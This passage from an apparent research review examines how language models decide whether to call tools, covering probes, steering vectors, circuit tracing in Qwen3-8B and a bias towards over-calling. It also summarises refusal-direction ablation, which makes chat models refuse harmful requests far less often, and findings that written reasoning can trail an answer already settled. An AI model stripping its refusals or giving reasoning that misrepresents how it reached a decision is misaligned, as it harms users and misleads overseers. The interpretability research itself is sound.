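The finding that flipped models often invent support therefore holds only for flips towards a call. The task explains part of this asymmetry. If a request lacks information that a tool requires, a model can call the tool only by making up the missing argument, and the judges count that as invented support. A model that declines to call the tool doesn't have to make anything up.

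The judges agreed on 62% to 93% of the examples, depending on the setting. Two judges choosing evenly at random among the six categories would agree one time in six. Esakkiraja and colleagues give the chance level as 1 in 36, which is the probability that both judges pick one particular category. The true chance level is higher than one in six because the judges favoured some categories. In the setting with 93% agreement, nearly all the agreed cases fell into two categories, and judges guessing at those frequencies would agree about 45% of the time.

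Agreement is still well above chance, so the categories capture something. But the judges' instructions also identified the steered response and the direction of steering, which may have made the judges more likely to find fault with that response.

### When the vector acted

Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model wrote, so a flip may not depend on the state before the reasoning. The vector could have changed the wording of the reasoning, which the model then followed, or it could have pushed the model directly towards the call marker after the reasoning ended.

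Steering changed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on than with it off. At α = 12 on When2Call, it turned 29% of text answers into calls without reasoning and 62% with it, and 18% of calls into text answers without reasoning and 49% with it. On BFCL, turning reasoning on raised the share of text answers that became calls from 27% to 53%, but raised the share of calls that became text answers only from 20% to 26%.

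With reasoning, the flip rate roughly doubled or more in three of the four comparisons. Reasoning should add few flips if the state at the end of the prompt fixed the decision, so much of the effect seems to arise while the model reasons. The two modes may also differ in how sensitive they are to the vector.

A cleaner experiment would add the vector only at the last prompt token, as Wu and colleagues do for tool choice, and leave the reasoning unsteered. If this flipped the model's decision, it would show that the early state can determine the call, though the effect might still pass through the reasoning. A second experiment would copy the steered reasoning into an unsteered run. If the model then made the same call, the text alone would be enough to produce it. Esakkiraja and colleagues report neither experiment.

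### Is the call decided or just predictable?

A probe may correctly predict a model's tool call before the model reasons, whether or not the model has already settled on one. Similarly, a teacher can often predict which answer a good student will reach on an exam question before the student has worked it out.

Some outcomes on When2Call are very predictable because some items come with no tools and others come with tools that can't answer the question. A classifier trained on the prompt text alone would be an obvious baseline for the probe. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report one, so we don't know how much their probe's AUROC exceeds what such a classifier would achieve.

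How much a model's hidden states reveal beyond the words of a text varies by task. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier that used only single words and word pairs detected toxic text and attempts to get around a model's safety training with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. On judging whether a text is positive or negative, it reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method based on hidden states. Researchers therefore have to measure this difference for tool calls too.

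A hidden state can also contain information that the model fails to use. Wu and colleagues could identify the correct tool from the hidden states of Gemma and Llama base models (versions not trained to follow instructions), even though these models were poor at writing the tool's name.

Another weakness of the BFCL results is that calls and non-calls come from different parts of the benchmark. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows how much this can matter in a related task, where Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Many of the "silent" examples came from ordinary dialogue, while the "speak" examples came from specially constructed scenarios, so a probe could succeed by recognising the source. Among examples of the same kind, the probe's AUROC before the reasoning was 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the text.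 Esakkiraja and colleagues' When2Call results don't depend on BFCL's division into parts, but they would also benefit from a comparison with a text-only classifier.

Repeated runs can also test for commitment. The hidden state at the last prompt token is the same every time a model receives a given prompt, so any difference between runs must arise later. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt eight times with some randomness in word choice. With reasoning off, Qwen3-4B called a tool in some runs but not others on 143 (12%) of 1,184 prompts that had no suitable tool. For these prompts, the early state sets the odds of a call but doesn't determine whether the model makes one. With reasoning on, the model makes far more random word choices before it acts. If it still took the same action in nearly every run, that would be better evidence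 of an early decision than a high AUROC.

The near-perfect prediction at the end of the reasoning is less surprising. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that the hidden state just before a model writes a name must contain whatever the model needs to produce that name, so a probe there may detect only the next word. In the baby Shark example, the reasoning already includes the call before it ends. The prediction before the reasoning largely avoids this problem, because the model is then about to start its reasoning rather than write a call.

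### Planning ahead in other tasks

Esakkiraja and colleagues cite two other studies as evidence that language models prepare for text they have yet to write. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude plans the rhyming word before it completes a line of poetry, and Pal and colleagues (2023) found that a single hidden state contained enough information to predict several later tokens. Both findings make an early tool decision more plausible. But a rhyme is only a line away, whereas the reasoning before a tool call can run to hundreds of tokens and may give the model reasons to change its decision.

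In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied longer reasoning in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions. They tried to predict the model's final answer at each stage of the reasoning in three ways. First, they used a probe that combined the hidden states of all the tokens written so far. Second, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. Third, they had another language model read the reasoning and judge whether it had indicated an answer yet.

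On MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the reader of the text took much longer to catch up. The model often seemed to have its answer while its text still read as if it were working the problem out. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, so the reasoning appears to help the model reach its answer on these questions.

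The contrast was measured by how differently the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a less sharp split between easy and hard questions.

Even on the easier questions, from MMLU, only 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses showed a fixed early answer, meaning that the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or more and never fell below that. The other responses contained about twice as many reconsiderations, backtracks and sudden realisations per step.

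Many tool decisions probably resemble the recall questions. A model needs little reasoning to match a weather tool to a question about the weather, or to rule out a volume control for playing a song. An early signal on such requests doesn't rule out that reasoning matters for harder decisions, such as when the model has to work through part of a problem to determine that it needs a tool.

Esakkiraja and colleagues attribute the dip early in the reasoning to uncertainty that the reasoning introduces. Boppana and colleagues' work suggests another explanation. Their ordinary linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, and they argue that one token in the middle of a long text is unlikely to encode the final answer consistently. The same may be true of tool calls. A token 5% of the way through the reasoning may mostly encode the phrase the model is writing, while the information about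 the call remains at the end of the prompt, where attention heads can still retrieve it.

Steering results are also mixed for reasoning models. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports some success in predicting one reasoning model's final answers with probes but little success in changing them by steering, although its method may have been too weak for such a model. It also gives a reason to expect early decisions. When a model is already confident, working out the answer again takes computation and gains little, so limited computing time favours shorter reasoning and less attention to contrary arguments.

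### Evidence that reasoning changes the decision

Ke and colleagues provide the closest test of Esakkiraja and colleagues' claim on tool calls by comparing Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. When no suitable tool was available, Qwen3-4B still called a tool 29.7% of the time without reasoning and 0.7% with it. When it needed a tool, it failed to call one slightly more often with reasoning (19.1%) than without (17.3%). Sun and colleagues also found fewer calls when they told Qwen3-14B to reason about whether it needed a tool.

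These figures show that a model makes different decisions when it reasons, but they do not show that the written reasoning causes the difference. Switching Qwen3's reasoning off adds an empty reasoning section to the prompt, so the hidden state before the first output token may also differ, and the model could in principle reach a different early decision in each mode.

To find out when the decision becomes readable, Ke and colleagues trained probes at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning. They examined unneeded calls and missed calls separately, so the probes could not succeed just by detecting whether a suitable tool was available. They also left out prompts where the model's action varied between runs. The table shows the probes' AUROC with reasoning on.

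| Model | Unneeded calls: end of prompt | Unneeded calls: end of reasoning | Missed calls: end of prompt | Missed calls: end of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.975 | 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.997 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.609 | 0.789 | 0.970 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.927 | 0.743 | 0.978 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.987 | 1.00 | 0.972 | 1.00 |

The results for missed calls support Esakkiraja and colleagues, since all four models show a strong signal before the reasoning starts. The results for unneeded calls are less consistent, and for Qwen3-4B, the model both groups tested, the early probe did only slightly better than guessing.

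AUROC can be misleading when one outcome is rare, so Ke and colleagues also report average precision, which is high only if the cases with the highest scores are unneeded calls. Average precision rose in every model between the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, from 0.083 to 0.676 in Qwen3-4B and from 0.415 to 0.674 in Qwen3-8B. They conclude that the decision to make an unneeded call forms during the reasoning. But reasoning makes such calls so rare that a few prompts could change these results considerably.

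Mendi and Bent found a clearer case of a late decision in a task where the model chooses whether to speak or stay silent. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, their probe on Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, close to the text-only classifier's. It reached 0.976 only at the end. They also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. In that version, the probe reached 0.997 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.621 for the text alone, so the method can detect an early decision. However, the probe's late rise in the reasoning model may occur simply because the text already states the decision by then.

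They therefore changed the reasoning itself. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of the model's decisions, and replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The filler result shows that much of the effect comes from disturbing the usual format, which pushes this model towards speaking regardless of what the reasoning contained. But decisions changed 12.6 percentage points less often when half of the real reasoning remained, which is evidence that the content matters too. At least for this model and task, the written reasoning does more than justify a decision already made.

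## What computation turns a prompt into a tool call?

With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B writes no intermediate text, so a single pass over the prompt must determine whether it calls a tool. Gong and colleagues traced that pass from the user's verb to the marker that opens a call. In their account, the scaffold makes calling a tool the default. Requests for discussion rather than action activate features that counteract this default, and later layers turn the resulting state into either the marker or ordinary text.

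### Prompts that differ in one verb

Each prompt offers the model one tool, write_file, which takes a file path and the text to write. The request names a file and asks the model to do something with the body of a function, whose definition and description follow. In one example, the function must check whether a typed name such as "aaleex" could be "alex" with some keys held down too long. Qwen3-8B starts a tool call when the request begins with "Save", but answers in text when only that word is changed to "Explore".

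Five "execution" verbs (add, build, complete, save and write) lead to calls, and five "analysis" verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review and study) lead to text. The tasks are programming problems in Python, Java and C++ from four public collections. Gong and colleagues kept a pair only if its execution verb led to a call and its analysis verb led to text, so the starting call rates of 100% and 0% result from this selection. They used 300 of the 500 pairs for the analysis and held out 200 for testing. The test pairs contain new problems but use the same ten verbs.

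A verb's effect depends on which tool is available. When the tool was write_file, "write" led to a call in all 100 requests and "review" in 4. When the tool was submit_review, "review" led to a call in all 100 and "write" in 34. The network must therefore relate the request to the available tool, and "review" counts as an analysis verb only when the model has no way to submit a review.

### From the verb to the last prompt token

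To locate the decision, Gong and colleagues patched hidden states from the execution run into the analysis run, one layer and position at a time. In the lower layers, patching mattered at the verb's position, as expected, since the prompts differ only in the verb. In higher layers, the effect moved to the last prompt token. Copying the state that enters layer 24 at this position (the model has 36 layers, counted from 0) restored the call on all 200 test prompts.

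Information about the verb reaches the last prompt token much earlier. From layer 1 on, a linear probe at that position could distinguish execution requests from analysis requests with an AUROC above 0.9. Since the verb determines whether the model makes a call in these pairs, the same probe would also predict the call, about twenty layers before the state that controls it has formed. The early signals that probes find in reasoning models could likewise come from wording that leads to a call rather than from a decision to make one.

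The preference for the marker itself appears later still. Researchers can estimate it with the logit lens, which multiplies a middle layer's hidden state by the output weights as if it were the final layer's. By this measure, the marker's logit differs by more than 1 between the two kinds of prompt only from layer 27 on. The MLPs that directly add the most to this difference are in layers 33 to 35.

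### The tool-call vector

To summarise the state at layer 24, Gong and colleagues averaged the difference between the two runs over the 300 analysis pairs:

μ_Δ = average of (h_execution − h_analysis), at the last prompt token, entering layer 24.

They then added this tool-call vector once, at that layer and position, to the analysis prompts in the test set. The marker's average logit rose from 25.11 to 32.50. Subtracting the vector from the execution prompts lowered it from 32.28 to 24.80. The sufficiency and necessity scores compare these changes with the gap that the verbs themselves produce:

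natural gap = 32.28 − 25.11 = 7.17

sufficiency = (32.50 − 25.11) / 7.17 = 1.03

necessity = (32.28 − 24.80) / 7.17 = 1.04

Scores close to 1 are expected if the later layers respond roughly linearly, because adding the average difference moves the average analysis state onto the average execution state, which would raise the average logit by about the whole gap. The individual decisions are more informative. Adding the vector turned every analysis prompt in the test set into a call, and subtracting it turned every execution prompt into a text answer, so the decision didn't depend on the other differences between the two runs that vary from task to task.

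As a control, Gong and colleagues tested neighbouring layers and random vectors of the same length. They fitted a new vector at each layer on 200 pairs and tested it on 300 others. The table shows the share of prompts that led to a call after each intervention.

| Layer | Analysis prompts, vector added | Analysis prompts, random vector added | Execution prompts, vector subtracted | Execution prompts, random vector subtracted |
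|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 82.0% | 0.0% | 45.7% | 100.0% |
| 23 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 12.0% | 99.7% |
| 24 | 100.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Layer 24 is the earliest of the four at which the vector works fully in both directions. It is also the only one at which a random vector had much effect, which the paper doesn't explain. About a fifth of the analysis prompts were close enough to a call at that layer for a random vector to trigger one. The vector also changes decisions in other domains and in long agent conversations, with varying success, and six other models have their own vectors that work similarly.

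### The default to call

Execution verbs might add a signal for calling, or analysis verbs might remove one that was already there, and either could produce the same difference between the two averages. Gong and colleagues therefore needed to know how often the model calls a tool when the verb favours neither execution nor analysis, and which part of the scaffold is responsible.

The neutral requests used the verbs consider, handle, take, use and process. Some prompts omitted various combinations of the role instructions, the tool description and the format template. The table shows the average probability, over 200 test tasks, that the first output token is the opening marker.

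| Scaffold | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Without the tool description | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Tool description replaced by neutral text of equal length | 0.731 | 0.155 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Without the format template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Empty | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

The format template alone makes a call almost certain, even when the prompt has an analysis verb and offers no tool to call. A simple explanation is that the template contains the marker that opens a call, so the model has just read the token it then produces. Without the template, that token appears nowhere in the prompt.

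The tool description makes the model more selective. Adding it to the role instructions and the template cuts the probability of a call on analysis requests from 0.411 to 0.004, while neutral requests still mostly lead to calls. Part of the drop comes from the longer prompt, since irrelevant filler of the same length cuts the probability to 0.155.

The default also depends on the user having set a task. With the complete scaffold, an empty message, a greeting and an unrelated question all failed to produce a call. On a separate set of 300 tasks, the call rate depended on the wording as follows:

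| Request | Call rate |
|---|---|
| Analysis verb and task | 0.0% |
| Task with no instruction | 32.3% |
| Neutral verb and task | 86.7% |
| Execution verb and task | 100.0% |

Gong and colleagues treat the 86.7% as the default. Relative to that, execution verbs barely change the call rate and analysis verbs suppress it. But "handle" and "process" are also instructions to do something, so they may raise the call rate themselves. Relative to the 32.3% for a task with no instruction, execution verbs add 68 points and analysis verbs subtract 32, which would make promotion the larger effect. Neither baseline is clearly right, because a task without an instruction is an odd request too. The call rates alone therefore don't establish that suppression matters more than promotion.

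### Where the vector comes from

Evidence from inside the network bears on this more directly. Write μ̂ for the tool-call vector scaled to length 1. At each layer l, Gong and colleagues measured how far apart the two runs of a pair are along this direction:

g_l = average of (h_execution − h_analysis) · μ̂.

The gap stays near zero through the first fifteen layers, grows slightly in the middle layers and rises steeply in layers 20 to 23. In these four layers, MLPs contribute 77.7% of the increase and attention heads 22.3%. The MLP in layer 23 makes the largest single contribution, 22.5, and the gap reaches about 60 at layer 24.

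To see what these MLPs respond to, they split the output into transcoder features. A feature f contributes to the gap by

κ_f = (a_execution − a_analysis) × (w_f · μ̂),

where the two a's are its average strengths on the two kinds of prompt and w_f is the direction it adds to the hidden state. Suppose a feature has a strength of 2 on execution prompts and 10 on analysis prompts, and each unit moves the state 0.5 away from a call. Its contribution is (2 − 10) × (−0.5) = +4. It widens the gap even though it does nothing to promote calls, because it holds the analysis prompts back. A feature that is stronger on execution prompts and pushes towards a call also contributes positively, so the sign of w_f · μ̂ is needed to tell promotion from suppression.

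The table groups these contributions by the kind of prompt on which each feature is more active and gives the sum of their absolute values for each group.

| Layer | Features more active on analysis prompts | Features more active on execution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 21 | 1.47 | 1.10 |
| 22 | 1.85 | 1.33 |
| 23 | 5.98 | 1.43 |
| Total | 9.54 | 4.79 |

Analysis-side features thus carry about two thirds of the total, mostly because of layer 23. This supports the suppression account, although execution-side features still carry the other third. The features may also miss much of what the MLPs do. The two figures for layer 23 add up to 7.41, so if they are on the same scale as the MLP's measured contribution of 22.5, the features explain at most a third of it.

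Gong and colleagues examined 640 of the most influential features and sorted 426 of them into families, using fixed rules about the words and prompts associated with each feature. The family with the largest total has 115 members, of which 102 are more active on analysis prompts and make a tool call less likely. One feature in this family, in layer 23, favours output tokens such as "nowhere", "none", "neither" and "nothing", and is most active on requests that begin with "discuss" or "explore".

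They describe this family as signalling that a tool is unnecessary, but this meaning of "unnecessary" has little to do with tool necessity as Sun and colleagues or Cheng and colleagues measure it. Changing "write" to "discuss" changes what the user wants done. The tasks in a pair are equally hard, and no model can write a file without write_file, whatever its abilities. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same features respond when a model can solve a problem by itself.

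### Silencing the suppressors

If these features suppress calls, setting them to zero should produce calls without any change to the request. Gong and colleagues chose the five features with the largest suppressing contributions on the 300 analysis pairs and set them to zero at the last prompt token of the test prompts. Calls on analysis prompts rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When random features from the same layers were set to zero instead, the rate was 2.5%. The paper gives no confidence intervals for its main results, but with 200 prompts, chance could shift a rate of 25.5% by about six percentage points either way.

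Of the 655,360 features, these five are the most likely to have an effect, but silencing them moved the hidden state only 5.3 units along the tool-call vector, or 8.8% of the gap. The model still responded with text to three-quarters of the analysis prompts.

A second experiment helps explain why so small a shift could change so many decisions. Gong and colleagues swapped the outputs of all four MLPs in layers 20 to 23 between the two prompts in each pair. Setting the average analysis state at 0 and the average execution state at 60, the interventions can be arranged by where they leave the hidden state along the vector:

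| Prompts | Approximate position | Call rate |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis, unchanged | 0 | 3.0% |
| Analysis, five features silenced | 5 | 25.5% |
| Execution, with MLP outputs from analysis prompts | 16 | 93.0% |
| Analysis, with MLP outputs from execution prompts | 45 | 95.0% |
| Execution, unchanged | 60 | 100.0% |

Most of the change from text answers to tool calls occurs in the first quarter of the distance from the analysis end to the execution end, so the model usually makes a call unless the state is close to the analysis end. We would expect this if calling is the default and a text answer requires a strong push.

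In the same table, giving execution prompts the MLP outputs of analysis prompts stopped only 7% of calls. It should have stopped most of them if these MLPs did all the suppressing, so the rest of the suppression must come from attention heads in these layers or from earlier layers.

The call rate also depends on more than the position along the vector. When Gong and colleagues swapped the MLP outputs on execution prompts, the call rate was 93.0%. Restoring everything except the position lowered it to 58.0%, although the position was the same in both cases. Restoring only the position raised the rate to 100% on execution prompts and cut it from 95.0% to zero on analysis prompts. The four MLPs alter thousands of numbers in the hidden state, but they affect the decision almost entirely through this one direction.

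### From the state to the opening marker

The state at layer 24 still has to raise the marker's logit above every other token's. Direct logit attribution identifies three attention heads in layers 29 and 33 that add much more to that logit on execution prompts. On those prompts, these heads attend less to the role instructions and more to the format template, where the marker appears. Since the scaffold is the same in both runs, the hidden state must cause the shift.

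Adding the tool-call vector at layer 24 to analysis prompts brought the three heads' direct contributions to within 6% of their values on execution prompts. The heads therefore respond to the state that the vector changes, but this doesn't show that they are essential to the call. When Gong and colleagues patched single heads from the execution run into the analysis run, the call rate rose from 3.6% to 21.3% for the head in layer 29, but only to 8.5% for one of the two heads in layer 33, and it fell slightly for the other. Patching a head in layer 25 raised the rate to 40.4%. That head's direct contribution hardly differed between the two kinds of prompt (a difference of 0.06, compared with 7.91 for the strongest head in layer 33), so it must act through later components.

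Patching the layer 34 MLP alone raised the call rate to 53.3%, the largest effect of any MLP. Patching the MLPs in layers 27 and 25 raised it to 52.3% and 44.8%. Within layer 34, Gong and colleagues highlighted feature F109925, which responds most strongly at the boundaries of tool descriptions and adds directly to the marker's logit. Its average strength is 124 on execution prompts and 68 on analysis prompts. Adding the tool-call vector to the analysis prompts raises their average to 126.

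They then changed only this feature on analysis prompts, setting it to the strength it has on execution prompts. The model called a tool on 37.0% of the 200 test prompts, compared with 6.5% for a control feature from the same layer. Patching the whole MLP produced calls on 41.0% of the same prompts, so this one feature accounts for most of the MLP's effect on the decision. Most prompts still led to text, however, so the feature alone doesn't determine whether the model calls a tool.

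### A single direction, but many components

The vector, the five suppressors and F109925 might suggest that a small circuit makes the decision on its own. Gong and colleagues searched for one with ACDC, an automated method that removes connections between components unless they affect the output. In Qwen3-8B, ACDC found 18 components joined by 63 connections. Copying the outputs of these 18 components from the execution run into the analysis run made the analysis run's score for a call match the execution run's.

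However, random sets of 18 components also closed 97.7% of the gap, so the selected set's success is weak evidence about the role of those particular components. The opposite test, replacing the 18 outputs in the execution run with those from the analysis run, was more discriminating. It removed about 60% of the gap and left the other 40%.

A second method, EAP-IG, ranks connections by their estimated effect. Researchers can then keep the highest-ranked connections and replace the rest with their values from the other run. The table shows how much of the gap each selection preserved.

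| Connections kept | Components involved | Share of the gap preserved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 139 | −0.5% |
| 10,000 | 553 | 28.4% |
| 30,000 | 805 | 47.0% |
| 100,000 | 1,075 | 80.9% |

The smallest selection includes 17 of the 18 components that ACDC found, yet it preserves nothing. Even 100,000 connections, which involve most of the network's heads and MLPs, leave a fifth of the gap unexplained. The tool-call vector is best understood as a place to summarise and change a widely distributed computation, rather than as the output of a few dedicated parts. Gong and colleagues write that they have not worked out in detail how the scaffold and the request combine to produce the vector.

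Patching results also vary with the choice of prompt pairs and the measure of success, according to earlier methodological work summarised in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026). Patching shows that a state contributes to a behaviour under one set-up, but it does not show that the researchers have found the model's whole procedure.

### A comparison with refusal

Gong and colleagues compare this arrangement with the way chat models refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average hidden state on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for three health benefits of yoga. Removing the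 vector's direction made them refuse harmful requests much less often.

The two vectors come from the same kind of calculation, and each can induce or suppress a behavior, but the interventions differ in scale. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at every position of one layer and removed its direction at every layer and position, whereas a single change at the last prompt token is enough to start or stop a tool call in the test pairs.

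Gong and colleagues take the parallel further, proposing that tool calling and refusal both consist of a strong default and a compact signal that overrides it. In refusal, the default would be to comply, and the refusal vector would be the override. The tool-call vector instead points towards the default, so its counterpart in refusal is the negative of the refusal vector. But Arditi and colleagues didn't test for this structure. They showed that one direction controls refusal, described this as an existence proof, and left open what the direction represents.

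*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the study that found Claude planning its rhymes, also examined a closer match, how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether it can answer a factual question. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default in any conversation with a user. When the question is about a famous person such as Michael Jordan, features for familiar names inhibit this group and the model answers. When the question is about an unknown name, Michael Batkin, nothing inhibits the group and the model apologises. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport.

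Here too, a default is paired with a suppressor, but the default is to decline and the suppressor lets the model answer. This is only part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues had to amplify the features far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question didn't make the model decline.

The default may also vary between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found features for refusing to answer in Qwen3-1.7B but no concentrated feature for making an answer up, and concluded that the model attempts an answer by default. A default to call in Qwen3-8B is therefore weak evidence that a model with different training has one.

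In Kazei's experiments, three different vectors, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, each turned most made-up answers into the opening words of a refusal. Several directions can have the same effect, so the success of the tool-call vector doesn't show that it is the one direction the network uses.

The other problem is that changing the first token may not change the rest of the response. Steering Qwen3-1.7B made it begin a refusal in up to 100% of cases, but only about a third of these openings became actual refusals. In the rest, the model went back to answering the question. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state gave the same result. Gong and colleagues measure only whether the first token is the call marker, so the 100% flip rates count calls that were opened, whether or not the model then wrote valid arguments or completed the task. Tool calls may be more likely than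 refusals to continue once started, because the marker commits a model to a format more firmly than the first words of a sentence do.

A model may also refrain from calling a tool for reasons these prompts don't cover, such as already knowing the answer, lacking a required argument or having no suitable tool. Work on refusal suggests that these cases could differ internally. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, with safety refusals more like one another than like refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. Yet steering along any of the 11 had much the same effect on how often models refused. Tool calls could work similarly, with a different suppressor for each reason, all acting on the same late state. Gong and colleagues allow for this, writing that the vector's success on other kinds of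 requests shows that the late state is shared, but not that it always forms the same way.

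## Why do models lean towards calling tools, and what does training change?

According to Gong and colleagues, the prompt scaffold makes calling a tool the default. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes an intrinsic bias hypothesis, in which the decision includes a push towards calling that stays the same however strongly a request activates features for or against a call.

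Shi and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on When2Call. When a request needed a tool, the models called one 92% to 99% of the time. When a request lacked a required detail, such as which song to play, they asked for it only 2% to 42% of the time. The researchers call this over-calling, but it differs from using a calculator for 20 + 20, because here the model does need the tool but calls it before it has the required information.

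### The margin and the offset

Shi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one middle-to-late layer of each model. They sorted each model's responses into tool calls and questions to the user, leaving out direct answers and admissions of inability. They picked the features whose strength at the last prompt token best separated the two groups. Five or fewer of these features usually predicted the type of response about as well as the whole hidden state.

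In the main analysis, they averaged the strengths of up to 25 calling features and 25 not-calling features and took the difference, which they call the signed margin:

m = average strength of calling features − average strength of not-calling features.

If only the stronger side mattered, a call and a question would be equally likely at m = 0. To test this, they fitted a curve with a constant term, the offset β₀:

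P(call) = σ(βm + β₀).

The slope β measures how sharply the decision responds to the margin. The model is equally likely to call or ask when the margin is m* = −β₀/β, so a positive offset β₀ moves this balance point below zero. In all six models m* was negative, so the not-calling features had to be stronger than the calling features before the model was as likely to ask as to call. For Qwen3.5-4B, β was 4.01 and m* was −0.53, which implies an offset of 2.13 and an 89% chance of a call when the two sets of features are equally strong.

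Take an invented request on which two calling features have strengths of 1.0 and 0.6 and two not-calling features have strengths of 1.1 and 0.9. The averages are 0.8 and 1.0, so m = −0.2. With Qwen3.5-4B's fitted values:

with the offset: σ(4.01 × (−0.2) + 2.13) = σ(1.33) = 0.79

without the offset: σ(4.01 × (−0.2)) = σ(−0.80) = 0.31

The model would probably call a tool even though the not-calling features are stronger.

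### Cancelling the offset

Shi and colleagues' steering method, Adaptive Margin-Calibrated Steering (AMCS), lowers every margin to cancel the offset, using a shift of δ = −β₀/β. For Qwen3.5-4B, the shift is −0.53, which moves the margin in the example from −0.2 to −0.73. The fitted curve then gives a 31% chance, the same as the features alone would give.

AMCS produces the shift by adding a vector, built from the features' directions, at every token of the response. Four fifths of the shift comes from weakening the calling features and one fifth from strengthening the not-calling ones. The table shows accuracy before and after steering, averaged over six choices of how many features to use. "Call" covers requests that need a call, and "ask" covers requests that lack a detail.

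| Model | Call (%) | Ask (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0 → 91.8 | 37.8 → 51.1 | 69.8 → 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5 → 91.7 | 37.6 → 54.6 | 69.9 → 75.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 98.6 → 89.8 | 2.3 → 9.4 | 55.2 → 53.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2 → 99.2 | 5.6 → 5.6 | 57.1 → 57.0 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91.7 → 86.7 | 34.7 → 45.9 | 66.0 → 68.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 92.0 → 89.9 | 41.7 → 45.8 | 69.3 → 70.1 |

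AMCS helped the four Qwen and Ministral models, though three of them lost between four and five points of accuracy on needed calls. It did not improve Gemma-3-4B and made Gemma-3-1B worse overall. Adding an instruction to ask before acting was much less selective. In Ministral-3-8B, the instruction raised accuracy on incomplete requests by 45 points but lowered accuracy on needed calls by 56 points.

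Excluding Gemma-3-1B, AMCS preserved 95.7% of needed calls, and almost all the needed calls it removed had margins in the lower half. The function names and arguments in the preserved calls were about as accurate as before. In Gemma-3-1B, even a weaker version of AMCS removed 24% of needed calls, and the accuracy of the remaining ones fell from 24.8% to 3.9%.

The offset explains only part of the problem, because the features themselves don't favour asking strongly enough. On incomplete requests, Qwen3.5-4B's average margin is −0.165, which is well above the balance point of −0.53, so the model usually calls. But that average is only just below zero, so cancelling the offset should still leave the model calling on nearly half of these requests. When the offset was cancelled, accuracy rose only to 51%.

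Reasoning acts on the margin. With reasoning on, the average margin on incomplete requests fell to −0.584 and accuracy rose from 36.3% to 59.3%, while accuracy on needed calls dropped by less than one point. The offset remained, as the chance of a call at m = 0 went from 89% to 93%. Even so, reasoning did more than AMCS to stop premature calls in this model.

### Is the offset really a built-in bias?

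The hypothesis treats m = 0 as the point of balanced evidence, but equal feature strengths need not be equal evidence. Each feature's direction has length 1, so a strength measures how far the feature moves the hidden state, and two moves of the same length can have very different effects on the call. Suppose that one unit of average calling strength adds 5 to the log-odds of a call, one unit of not-calling strength subtracts 3, and there is no constant. At strengths of 1 and 1, the log-odds are +2 and the model calls 88% of the time. In a curve with a single slope for both sides, this imbalance would appear as an offset. Fitting a separate slope for each side would help distinguish unequal effects from a constant offset, but Shi and colleagues don't report such a fit.

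They varied how they built the margin. The balance point stayed below zero in 34 of 36 settings when they retrained the autoencoders with other layers, other numbers of active features and another random seed, in 35 of 36 when they changed the number of selected features, and in all 18 when they changed the scaling. The sign of the offset is therefore fairly stable, but its size varies. For Ministral-3-8B, the chance of a call at m = 0 ranged from 43% to 91% across autoencoders. For Gemma-3-4B, it was only 25% with five features on each side. All these checks reuse the same model responses.

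The offset partly reflects how often the model calls. Shi and colleagues fitted Qwen3.5-4B's curve to 1,889 calls and 419 questions. In a logistic fit, reweighting the two groups to equal size would lower the constant by ln(1889/419), or about 1.5, leaving an offset of 0.6 and a 65% chance of a call at m = 0. Reweighting may also remove some genuine bias, since a biased model makes more calls, but the 89% still depends on the mix of examples.

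The offset was also positive on another benchmark, ACEBench, in both Qwen and both Ministral models, using the features from When2Call unchanged. In these models, the chance of a call at m = 0 ranged from 64% to 99%. The Gemma models called a tool on nearly every request, so no curve could be fitted for them.

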